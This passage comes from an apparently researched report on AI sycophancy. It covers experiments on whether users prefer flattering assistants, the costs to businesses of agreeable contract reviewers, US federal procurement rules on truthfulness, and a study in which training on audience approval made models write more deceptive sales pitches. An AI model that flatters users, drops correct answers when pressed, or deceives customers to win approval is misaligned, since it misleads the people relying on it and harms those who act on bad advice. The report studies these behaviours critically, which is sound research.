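| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 44.7% | 53.6% | Not significantly different from baseline |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 8.7% | 53.6% | Not significantly different from baseline |

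All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the more agreeable ones gave up correct answers more readily. Users still liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the baseline, and trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. A developer choosing between the two by user ratings would release the baseline, even though it was right 60% of the time under pressure, compared with 82% for the objective version.

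However, the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different conversations. Participants rated the versions on policy questions that had no right answer, so they could not benefit from the objective version's greater accuracy, and nobody in the study chose a false answer over a true one.

The objective version was also curt, since its instructions told it to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers brief, and not soften corrections so much that they became unclear. Users may have disliked that style more than the disagreement, and Naveed and Fain say their design can't separate the two. One result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that the disagreement mattered. They wrote some replies to sound like a warm, chatty friend and others to sound like a machine, and the difference had no significant overall effect on how people rated the replies' quality or whether they would return.

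Naveed and Fain also tested whether candor had practical benefits. They had 198 people draft two emails, such as a complaint about a noisy neighbor, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. People with the objective version added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic version. The final emails, graded by another language model, didn't differ significantly in quality, perhaps because the task was easy.

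### More flattery than the default

The two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users more than the baseline did but did not get higher ratings. In a much larger experiment, extra agreement made people like the assistant less. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study. Participants decided, for example, how to split money between a savings account and a stock fund, how much to give to a stranger, or what tax a household owed. In most tasks, their payment depended on their choices.

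Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, others decided after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest decided after chatting with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning." Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary one was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the other.

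After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect, so everyone had a small reason to choose seriously. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less inclined to choose it again, but that evidence is weaker, because a difference that large could occur by chance almost one time in ten if people had no real preference.

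The ordinary chatbot also improved people's decisions in spite of its bias. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up:

polarization = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

When people decided alone, those leaning toward the larger amount, such as giving the stranger more, ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those leaning toward the smaller amount. A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices on a task vary. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the higher group came down by 0.11 and the lower group came up by 0.10, which closed about a fifth of the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

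Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the groups further apart. The likely reason it didn't is that people who lean one way have often overlooked the arguments for the other. They already know most of what the chatbot says in support of their view, so the 38% of its arguments that oppose that view can influence them more than the 62% that support it.

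This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants became more convinced that they were right. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, that study compared two assistants and had no group that thought about the conflict alone. Some of the difference in conviction may have arisen because people lost confidence when the disapproving assistant told them they were wrong. The tasks also differed. Someone splitting savings between two accounts can use a fact they had overlooked, whereas someone in a quarrel may mainly need to hear the other person's side, which the sycophantic assistant seldom mentioned.

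Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether their ordinary chatbot was typical by sending 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. On average, these models favored the user's leaning about as much as the ordinary chatbot did, and far less than the deliberately sycophantic one. The researchers found no clear tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic than older ones, and concluded that companies could build more sycophantic models but are choosing not to.

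The survey covers only first replies to messages about economic decisions. About a quarter of the replies argued for neither side, and the researchers scored these as balanced. The models also ran on the researchers' own instructions, without the stored user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found to increase inappropriate agreement. A consumer app built on the same model could be considerably more sycophantic than the survey suggests.

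### Why the results differ

The studies compared different parts of a range that runs from harsh criticism to constant praise.

| Study | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Task | Measure | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One-sided critic | Close to an ordinary assistant | Personal conflicts | Ratings and stated plans to return | The more agreeable one |
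| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral or challenging | Sycophantic | Personal advice | Stated choice among three | The more agreeable one, by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Ordinary | Policy discussion | Ratings | The more agreeable one |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Soft- or hard-sycophantic | Policy discussion | Ratings | No significant difference |
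| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Extra sycophantic | Economic decisions | Ratings, and a choice that could take effect | The less agreeable one |

People preferred an ordinary assistant to a critical or strict one, but they didn't prefer an extra-flattering assistant to an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, the results in the table don't conflict, because users like moderate agreeableness but don't want more than that.

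The evidence for the upper limit is weaker than it looks in the table. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version. Satisfaction with the baseline was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a more flattering version to score higher, and the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 points. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 10,000 chats, but in most of their tasks participants could earn money by deciding well, and a chatbot that spent the three-minute chat encouraging them had less time to give them useful information.

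People could prefer more agreement in personal advice, where support is part of what they want. Chatbot Arena's voters also favored unwarranted agreement most strongly in this kind of conversation. Neither study of personal matters compared an ordinary assistant with a more flattering one. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic version behaved much like an ordinary assistant, and the experiment with three assistants didn't include the default GPT-4o, so the winning assistant could have been more or less flattering than the default.

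The clearest counterexample from outside the laboratory is HH, which flattered people more than GG and still brought more of them back each day. If the flattery contributed to this, users can reward flattery well above the level they publicly complain about.

How the researchers measured preference probably matters less than what they compared. People commit to nothing by saying they would return to an assistant, so a choice with consequences should be more reliable. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave similar answers when rating and when choosing, but the choice had only a 1% chance of counting, so they had little reason to think harder about it than about a rating. No one has yet offered people a real choice between an ordinary assistant and a strict one.

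An average can also hide two groups with opposite tastes. If some people want as much validation as possible and others want none, a moderate assistant may get the best average rating without being anyone's favorite. The 273 people who chose the sycophantic assistant and the 227 who didn't may differ in this way. If so, letting people choose a personality would suit them better than any single default.

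If users do prefer a moderate level of flattery, engagement metrics will discourage developers from making assistants either much more flattering than they are today or more candid. That would explain the lack of any clear upward trend among the 54 models. But the same pattern would appear if users still rewarded more flattery and developers resisted it, as OpenAI did when it penalized sycophancy in training GPT-5.

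### Truthfulness as a stated wish

People rarely ask for flattery when they describe what they want from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments collected from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Many of the users it quotes found ChatGPT's praise irritating or had stopped trusting it. One, who was relying on ChatGPT for a startup, tested it with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirmation and said it helped. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who had already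 noticed it, and their sample can't show how common either view is.

People can reward a flattering answer because they believe it is true, so the experiments don't quite establish that people ask for truth and then reward flattery. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write down their impressions of the assistant, about 7% of those who had used a sycophantic version called it objective or unbiased without being prompted, compared with 8% of those who had used the other version. People who can't tell the two versions apart may rate the agreeable one more highly and still sincerely want the truth.

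Sometimes people recognize the truth and dislike it. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. Users who hear an unwelcome fact about their business plan can blame the plan, but they can't deflect an unwelcome fact about themselves in the same way.

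Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants how reliable each assistant is before they choose. For example, participants might learn that one version keeps its correct answers under pressure 82% of the time and the other 60% of the time. If most still chose the less reliable version, they would be knowingly trading accuracy for comfort. If most switched to the more reliable one, the accuracy-approval gap would mostly reflect missing information, and a developer could narrow it by publishing such figures.

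### Preferences over weeks and months

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and none followed people's own use of an assistant for months. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also describes the longest, a three-week trial with 1,364 people. The researchers assigned each participant to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed a personal topic with it 12 times. The topics involved questionable behavior, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do some harm.

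Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start than users of the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks, even though neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

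This counts against the idea that people quickly tire of flattery. However, the participants never saw the same assistant praise other people's bad ideas, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025.

The trial can't show whether flattery keeps people coming back, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid participants to attend, with a $10 bonus for completing all 12. About 84% of participants finished, with no significant difference between the assistants, as one would expect when people are paid to return.

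Only a developer could run the missing experiment at full scale. The developer would randomly assign new users to the ordinary assistant or a more candid one, then compare how many in each group were still using or paying for it after six months.

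## What business buyers ask for and how they check it

A business can often test an assistant on old cases from its records whose outcomes it knows, which few individuals can do. An insurer knows which of last year's claims were fraudulent, and a law firm knows which contracts ended in a dispute. The business can use these cases to find out, before buying, whether a more candid assistant would save it money. Whether it does so depends on who pays for mistakes and what the buyer chooses to measure.

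### What a missed error costs

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to check 1,000 contracts that its staff drafted, 100 of which contain an error. A candid assistant misses 20 of the errors. An agreeable one, which tends to accept the drafter's view that a contract is fine, misses 50. If each missed error costs $2,000 to fix later, the agreeable assistant costs the company $60,000 more.

The candid reviewer will probably also raise more false alarms. In the table, it wrongly flags 108 of the 900 sound contracts, while the agreeable one wrongly flags 18. Each false alarm costs $100 in employee time to clear.

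| | Candid reviewer | Agreeable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 50 |
| Sound contracts wrongly flagged | 108 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts out of 1,000 | 872 | 932 |
| Cost of missed errors | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $10,800 | $1,800 |
| Total cost | $50,800 | $101,800 |

The extra false alarms cost $9,000, so the candid reviewer still saves the company $51,000. The model's price hardly matters by comparison. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, reading a 10,000-token contract and writing a 1,000-token report costs six cents, or $60 for the whole batch.

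If a missed error cost only $200, the agreeable reviewer would be the better choice, because the candid reviewer would save $6,000 on errors but lose $9,000 on false alarms. Ranking the two by overall accuracy can also mislead the buyer. Most contracts are sound, so the agreeable reviewer gives the correct verdict more often (93.2% of the time against 87.2%), even though it is twice as expensive at the original cost per missed error.

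The company also has to bear the loss itself. If it reviews contracts for clients at a fixed fee, and the clients pay for errors found later, the agreeable reviewer saves the company $9,000 unless clients complain or leave. Something similar can happen within a company when one department chooses the assistant and another pays for the errors.

### Why checking changes what suppliers offer

Economists have studied a similar problem in the news business. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model customers who can't directly tell how good a news source is. When a report surprises such a customer, either something surprising has happened or the source has made a mistake. Even a reasonable customer will therefore think better of a source whose reports match what they already believed. As a result, news firms that want a reputation for quality slant their reports toward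 their customers' beliefs.

A simplified version with a contract reviewer shows how this works. A manager thinks a contract is 70% likely to be sound. The supplier of the reviewer is either excellent, meaning always right, or ordinary, meaning right 80% of the time, and the manager considers the two equally likely. An excellent supplier approves 70% of such contracts. An ordinary one that reports honestly approves 62%, which is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the manager's opinion of the supplier after each verdict:

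P(excellent, after an approval) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 53%

P(excellent, after an objection) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 44%

An ordinary supplier loses standing by objecting, even though its objections are right 63% of the time. It can regain that standing only if the manager later learns the truth. Call the chance of this m. A verdict that proves right raises the manager's opinion to 56%, and one that proves wrong reduces it to zero, because an excellent supplier never errs. An ordinary supplier that thinks it has found an error can expect:

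standing if it objects = (1 − m) × 0.44 + m × 0.63 × 0.56

standing if it approves = (1 − m) × 0.53 + m × 0.37 × 0.56

The two are equal when m is about 38%. If the manager finds out the truth less often than that, the supplier looks better on average by approving a contract it believes is flawed.

A wary manager would expect some of this slant and give less credit for approvals, which reduces the slant but doesn't remove it. If the truth almost never comes out, the supplier approves about a fifth of the contracts it thinks are flawed. Approvals and objections then earn equal credit, so the slant doesn't improve the supplier's reputation, and the manager gets worse advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly find that bias can leave everyone in the market worse off.

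Training or selecting models by customers' impressions puts AI developers under the same pressure, even though they don't decide on each answer as an editor decides on a story. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when customers get independent evidence of the truth, and they predict that competition can help because customers can check one source against another. A company can get some of that benefit by running the same contract through models from two developers, though the benefit is smaller if both models tend to miss the same errors.

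### Choosing a task and testing the models

Buyers usually start by choosing a task, and some tasks expose flattery much faster than others. If an assistant approves a programmer's faulty code, the code may fail its tests within minutes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams about AI agents in use or on trial. One team said that feedback in insurance can come as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

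The same researchers also surveyed people who build agents. Of the 66 who answered a question about why they built one, 80% chose higher productivity and 72% chose fewer hours of human work, while only 12% chose reducing risk. Respondents could choose several reasons. The teams interviewed commonly measured productivity by how long a task took from start to finish. An agreeable contract reviewer does very well by that measure because it flags 68 contracts for staff to look at, compared with 188 for the candid one, but the timing doesn't count the 30 additional errors it misses.

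The next step is to test candidate models. Developers publish scores on standard tests, but *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these scores may be selective or hard to compare across suppliers. The paper ranks models separately for different kinds of financial work and finds that the order varies substantially. It recommends using such rankings as a first filter, then running targeted tests where a model looks weak.

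*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a case of hidden characteristics, the economist's term for product qualities that the buyer can't observe. Buyers can rely on signals, such as a model's scores on published tests of truthfulness, or screen the model themselves by trying to make it misbehave. The company could screen the contract reviewer simply by running each old contract twice, once without comment and once with a note from the drafter saying that it looks fine. If the model misses 20 errors without the note and 50 with it, the 30 additional misses are due to sycophancy. A company that tested only the contracts without the note might find the two reviewers equally good.

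Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring after release. The other five built their own sets, one from scratch with experts and four from material such as old logs and support tickets. In regulated fields, collecting and labeling the cases could take months.

Smaller teams seem to work even more informally. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly by buying access through an API. Twelve began with "vibe checks," the kind of informal trial OpenAI's staff gave HH. None ran the large standard test suites on their own products, and one called such tests "bordering on useless" for that purpose. A vibe check can catch flattery, as it did at OpenAI, but a tester who enjoys the flattery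 may miss it.

The number of test cases also matters. A random sample of 100 contracts would contain about ten errors, of which the candid reviewer would miss two on average and the agreeable one five. With ten errors and independent mistakes, the agreeable reviewer would have about an 11% chance of doing at least as well as the candid one. A company could avoid this result by choosing old contracts that it knows were faulty, so that the test contains 100 errors instead of ten.

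### Running a pilot

In a pilot, a limited group of employees or customers uses the assistant for real work. Flattery is perhaps most likely to help a model at this stage, because the people using it are often the ones who judge it. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom collected feedback from users, often through thumbs-up buttons or star ratings. Six questioned how useful such simple signals were. One, who worked on legal research, pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several specific ways an answer went wrong.

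Users can also be pleased when an assistant fails. A researcher working on a voice system for cars described tests in which the assistant did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers recognized a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the assistant had done exactly what they wanted.

A business can accidentally make an assistant less candid through its standing instructions. Naveed and Fain told their soft-sycophantic version to "minimize expressions of doubt or uncertainty" because doubt might undermine the user's confidence. A company that wants its assistant to sound professional might easily write something similar. They told their hard-sycophantic version to give way whenever a user objected and to assume that the user knew better or had more context. Employees often do have more context, so giving way may look like good judgment until somebody checks the result.

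Expert review is a better safeguard. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees worked with specialists, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Review works best if the reviewers don't know what the employee hoped to hear and the company records errors separately from satisfaction. A pilot could then show that staff prefer one assistant but make fewer mistakes with another, though the buyer would still have to decide whether to give them the one they like less.

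### Contracts, monitoring and switching

The company can make test performance a requirement in its contract with the vendor. It could require that the model miss no more than 25 of the 100 errors in its test set, including when the drafter has said that the document under review looks fine. A model that tends to agree with the drafter would fail that requirement. If the vendor contract covered only security, availability and price, the company would have no grounds to complain about missed errors.

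Developers also change and retire models, so a test result from January may no longer apply by June. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to negotiate a period in which they can test a replacement on their own cases while the old model is still available. Zava also recommends testing the service that staff will use, because a demonstration may run on a separate version. The time available can be short. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing tools, called Evals, to shut down on the same day, so some buyers had to change models and testing methods at once.

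Once the assistant is in regular use, most teams rely on people to catch its mistakes. Among 31 practitioners who answered Pan and colleagues' question about evaluation, 74% used human checks, 52% used another language model as a judge, and many used both. In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of its verdicts. Some teams sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

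The company would find a confident approval of a faulty contract only through the random sample. The agreeable reviewer approves 932 contracts, including 50 with missed errors, and the candid one approves 812, including 20. If the company rechecks a random 5% of the approvals, it will find two or three of the agreeable reviewer's faulty approvals and about one of the candid reviewer's. A manager could easily attribute that difference to chance. The company would do better to add contracts with known errors to the ordinary workload from time to time and count how many the assistant catches.

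This difficulty may help explain why reliable public accounts of workplace harm from agreeable assistants are scarce. An employer has little reason to publicize such a mistake and may never connect it to the assistant. *Beacon* (2025) gives an invented example in which a manager is writing a performance review for an employee who is going through a divorce. The sycophantic answer praises the manager's empathy and recommends a positive review that focuses on the employee's potential. The candid answer recommends an honest review with separate offers of support, because inflated praise could hold back the employee's development and be unfair to colleagues. If the manager followed the sycophantic answer, those harms would fall on other people over months or years, and no monitoring system would record them.

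Even a buyer that discovers the problem may not switch. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent whose instructions and tests were built around the old one, so some teams keep older models running alongside the new. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large companies in which 81% were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Using several models makes comparison easier, but the survey also found that switching costs were rising and that many companies kept older OpenAI models because they worked "well enough." A company could hold that view of a model for a long time without noticing that it approves faulty contracts.

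### What buyers say they want

Surveys give only indirect evidence about the demand for candor. Wang and colleagues report a survey of executives at vice-president level or above from firms with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An outside company ran the survey. It didn't choose the executives at random, and the sample may overrepresent companies that are ahead in using AI. Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and they disclose this interest.

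Fifty-four percent of respondents said that models that reason at length before answering had sped up their adoption of AI. Their reasons included quicker results, easier integration with existing systems, and greater trust because of accuracy and explainability. For applications, 65% preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing.

"Trust" has several meanings in these answers. Wang and colleagues report that about 80% of companies were comfortable using models hosted directly by their developers, up from about 40% in March 2024, and treat the increase as a sign of growing trust. This measures whether companies are willing to send their data to OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could be confident that its data is secure without knowing whether the model flatters its staff.

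Pan and colleagues' survey is academic, though some of its authors work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and companies that sell AI, including Google and Amazon, gave gifts to the project. The researchers recruited through AI events, an online course and professional networks between July and October 2025. They received 306 responses and focused on the 86 from people with a system in use or in a pilot. These respondents mostly build agents rather than sign contracts as executives. When they ranked their development priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%.

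The emphasis on reliability is the closest either survey comes to a demand for candor. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a set period in a set environment. This definition covers candor only if the buyer counts unwarranted agreement as a failure.

Neither study's main findings cover whether buyers want an assistant that disagrees with their staff, or how much they would pay for one. A useful survey would have to ask about the tradeoff directly, for example by having executives choose between an assistant that employees rate 4.4 out of 5 and one rated 3.8 that catches 30 more of every 100 errors. Even then, many executives might choose the assistant that catches more errors in the survey but buy the higher-rated one after a pilot.

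There is better evidence on how well companies can check what they buy. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft teams that were adding language models to software, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating the results, and 46.5% said they chose their measures ad hoc. If teams with Microsoft's resources struggle with this, many smaller buyers probably can't tell a candid model from an agreeable one.

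### Truthfulness in US government contracts

The US government is one large buyer that has put truthfulness into its purchasing rules. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which set two principles for the language models that agencies buy: "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer truthfully when users want factual information or analysis, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

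*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must include the principles in new contracts for language models and had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. It isn't binding for national security systems, but OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too.

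At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can ask how training affected the model's factual accuracy, what standing instructions it has for handling incomplete information, and how it scored on tests of bias, honesty or accuracy. OMB also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

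A critique in Lawfare objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts a free pass. The first objection is stronger, because a vendor can meet the minimum requirements with documents it wrote, and the agency doesn't have to run any tests of its own. "Free pass" is too strong, since agencies are supposed to amend existing contracts before extending them, but a long contract could run for years before that happens.

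Agencies have since put the memo into practice in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its contracting staff in May. On October 20, the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy, John Tenaglia, told defense buyers that they had to comply and gave them templates for requesting documents and writing contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

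The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has gone further on testing. Its AI clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation," a change to purchasing rules that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of contracts on November 6, with formal rulemaking to follow.

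The final clause has weaker truthfulness requirements for vendors than earlier versions did. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June draft required models to put accuracy first and barred vendors from building in partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the language on ideology was removed and that vendors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually. The model must still acknowledge uncertainty.

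But GSA kept the government's right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing, and to suspend use of a model at any time. If a vendor identifies a material change that makes answers less truthful, it must report the change within seven days. Zava adds that before replacing a model, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency test the successor alongside it for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. If an outside developer controls the retirement date, the vendor only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and do its best to provide access.

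These powers resemble the independent evidence in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model if agencies use them. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, so it is too early to tell whether they will. Agencies would also need a test for sycophancy, which neither OMB's list of documents nor the factors GSA names specifically mention. Truth-seeking covers only part of candor. It should stop a model from confirming an official's false claim when the official asks for facts, but it doesn't clearly require the model to point out a flaw in a plan that the official only wanted help writing up.

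The neutrality principle could even work against candor. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so vendors know some of the buyer's beliefs. If officials judge disputed answers by those beliefs instead of independent evidence, a vendor can protect its contract by slanting answers toward those beliefs. GSA's decision to drop most of the ideological language reduces that risk in its own contracts, but the order and OMB's memo still apply both principles across the government.

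## Business uses that reward agreement or persuasion

When a business buys an assistant, a bad answer can harm the business or its customers. For example, an electronics retailer might use the same model to check stock orders and to advise shoppers on its website.

| Use | Who pays | Who talks to the assistant | Who loses first from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private subscription | Subscriber | Subscriber | Subscriber |
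| Checking a stock order | Retailer | Purchasing employee | Retailer |
| Advising a shopper | Retailer | Shopper | Shopper |

A retailer has good reason to want an AI assistant to be candid about its stock orders, though the employee who wrote an order may prefer quick approval. But the retailer may earn more from an assistant that persuades shoppers than from one that tells them everything they need to know.

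### Employee ratings and seat usage

Companies that buy workplace assistants often track much the same things as developers of consumer assistants. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, comes with a dashboard for the customer's managers. Microsoft counts employees as active users if they have used Copilot at least once in the past 28 days. It measures retention by counting returning users, who were active in both the current period and the one before. Managers can also see how many employees use Copilot at least 11 times in a period and how many have a license but don't use it.

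In March 2026, Microsoft added a "satisfaction rate," which combines employees' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the past 28 days and appears under the heading "Impact" (Microsoft, 2026). zachminers (2025), a Microsoft employee, announced in *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard* that managers would also see how their share of active users compared with the top 10% and top 25% of similar companies.

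These measures could easily mislead a buyer. One of the two contract reviewers compared earlier saved its company $51,000 by catching 30 more errors than the other. If the employees who drafted the contracts gave a thumbs-up to every approval and a thumbs-down to every objection, that reviewer would have a satisfaction rate of 81%, and the more agreeable reviewer would have 93%. Real employees rate few answers, and some would be grateful for a caught error, so the gap would probably be smaller. But a manager who looked only at ratings and active users would not see the $51,000 in savings.

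Microsoft uses similar figures to show investors that Copilot is doing well. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats, satisfaction scores that had doubled in three quarters, and weekly engagement on par with Outlook and Teams. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had earlier described weekly use at that level as a sign that AI was becoming "a habit," according to The Decoder. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that by October, satisfaction had risen by nearly another 20% in a quarter and daily users by nearly 50%. Microsoft attributes the gains to better quality and speed, and employees have good reasons to like a faster assistant, so these figures don't show that Copilot flatters them.

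Some employers reward employees for using AI. In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture began counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and told them that use would be a "visible input" to promotion decisions, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Two people familiar with the policy called some of the tools "broken slop generators." Burleigh's *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (2026) reports that KPMG and Ring also tie employees' careers or pay to their use of AI.

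At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the AI tokens they used. The total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Amazon employees reportedly ran an internal tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes both cases and links them to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies soon dropped the tracking and that an Amazon executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

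Compulsory use is a poor measure of an assistant's value, but it may also weaken the incentive to flatter. Someone who has to log in every week to be promoted will return to a blunt assistant as readily as to a flattering one. Voluntary ratings are more likely to reflect the same preferences consumers have, because employees who must use the assistant can still give it a thumbs-down for disagreeing with them.

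Usage-based pricing gives buyers another reason to judge an assistant by more than how much it is used. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending, Fortune reported. The number of Copilot customers paying by use grew by more than 75% in the quarter before Nadella's October call. On that call, he said he didn't want customers using tokens for their own sake. A company with a large bill is likely to ask what the tokens achieved. That should expose an assistant that wastes time, but one that approves a bad stock order in a short answer would still seem like good value because the answer costs little.

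### Training a model to win customers

When an assistant talks to shoppers, the retailer can measure success directly in sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on that measure. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. For all three tasks, the researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

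The audience was 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Many seem to have come from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two pitches, wrote down some thoughts and picked which product to buy.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to write more like the winner. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the pitches. In both cases, training lowers a quantity called the loss:

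loss with rejection fine-tuning = −log p(winning pitch)

loss with text feedback = −log p(winning pitch) − λ Σ log p(comment_i)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, comment_i is the comment from character i, and Σ sums over all 20 characters. The weight on predicting comments, λ, was 1. Neither formula contains a term for truth.

The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products. They used GPT-4o to classify whether a pitch was deceptive or unfair by US consumer law standards. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 18 of 20 sample pitches.

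| Model and training method | Contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The original model's pitch for a Garmin watch case included no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials." After text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

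The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. One version won 56.3% of its contests, 6.3 points above half, and its misleading pitches rose 5.7%. The other won 55.9%, and its misleading pitches rose 14.0%, or about three more per thousand pitches.

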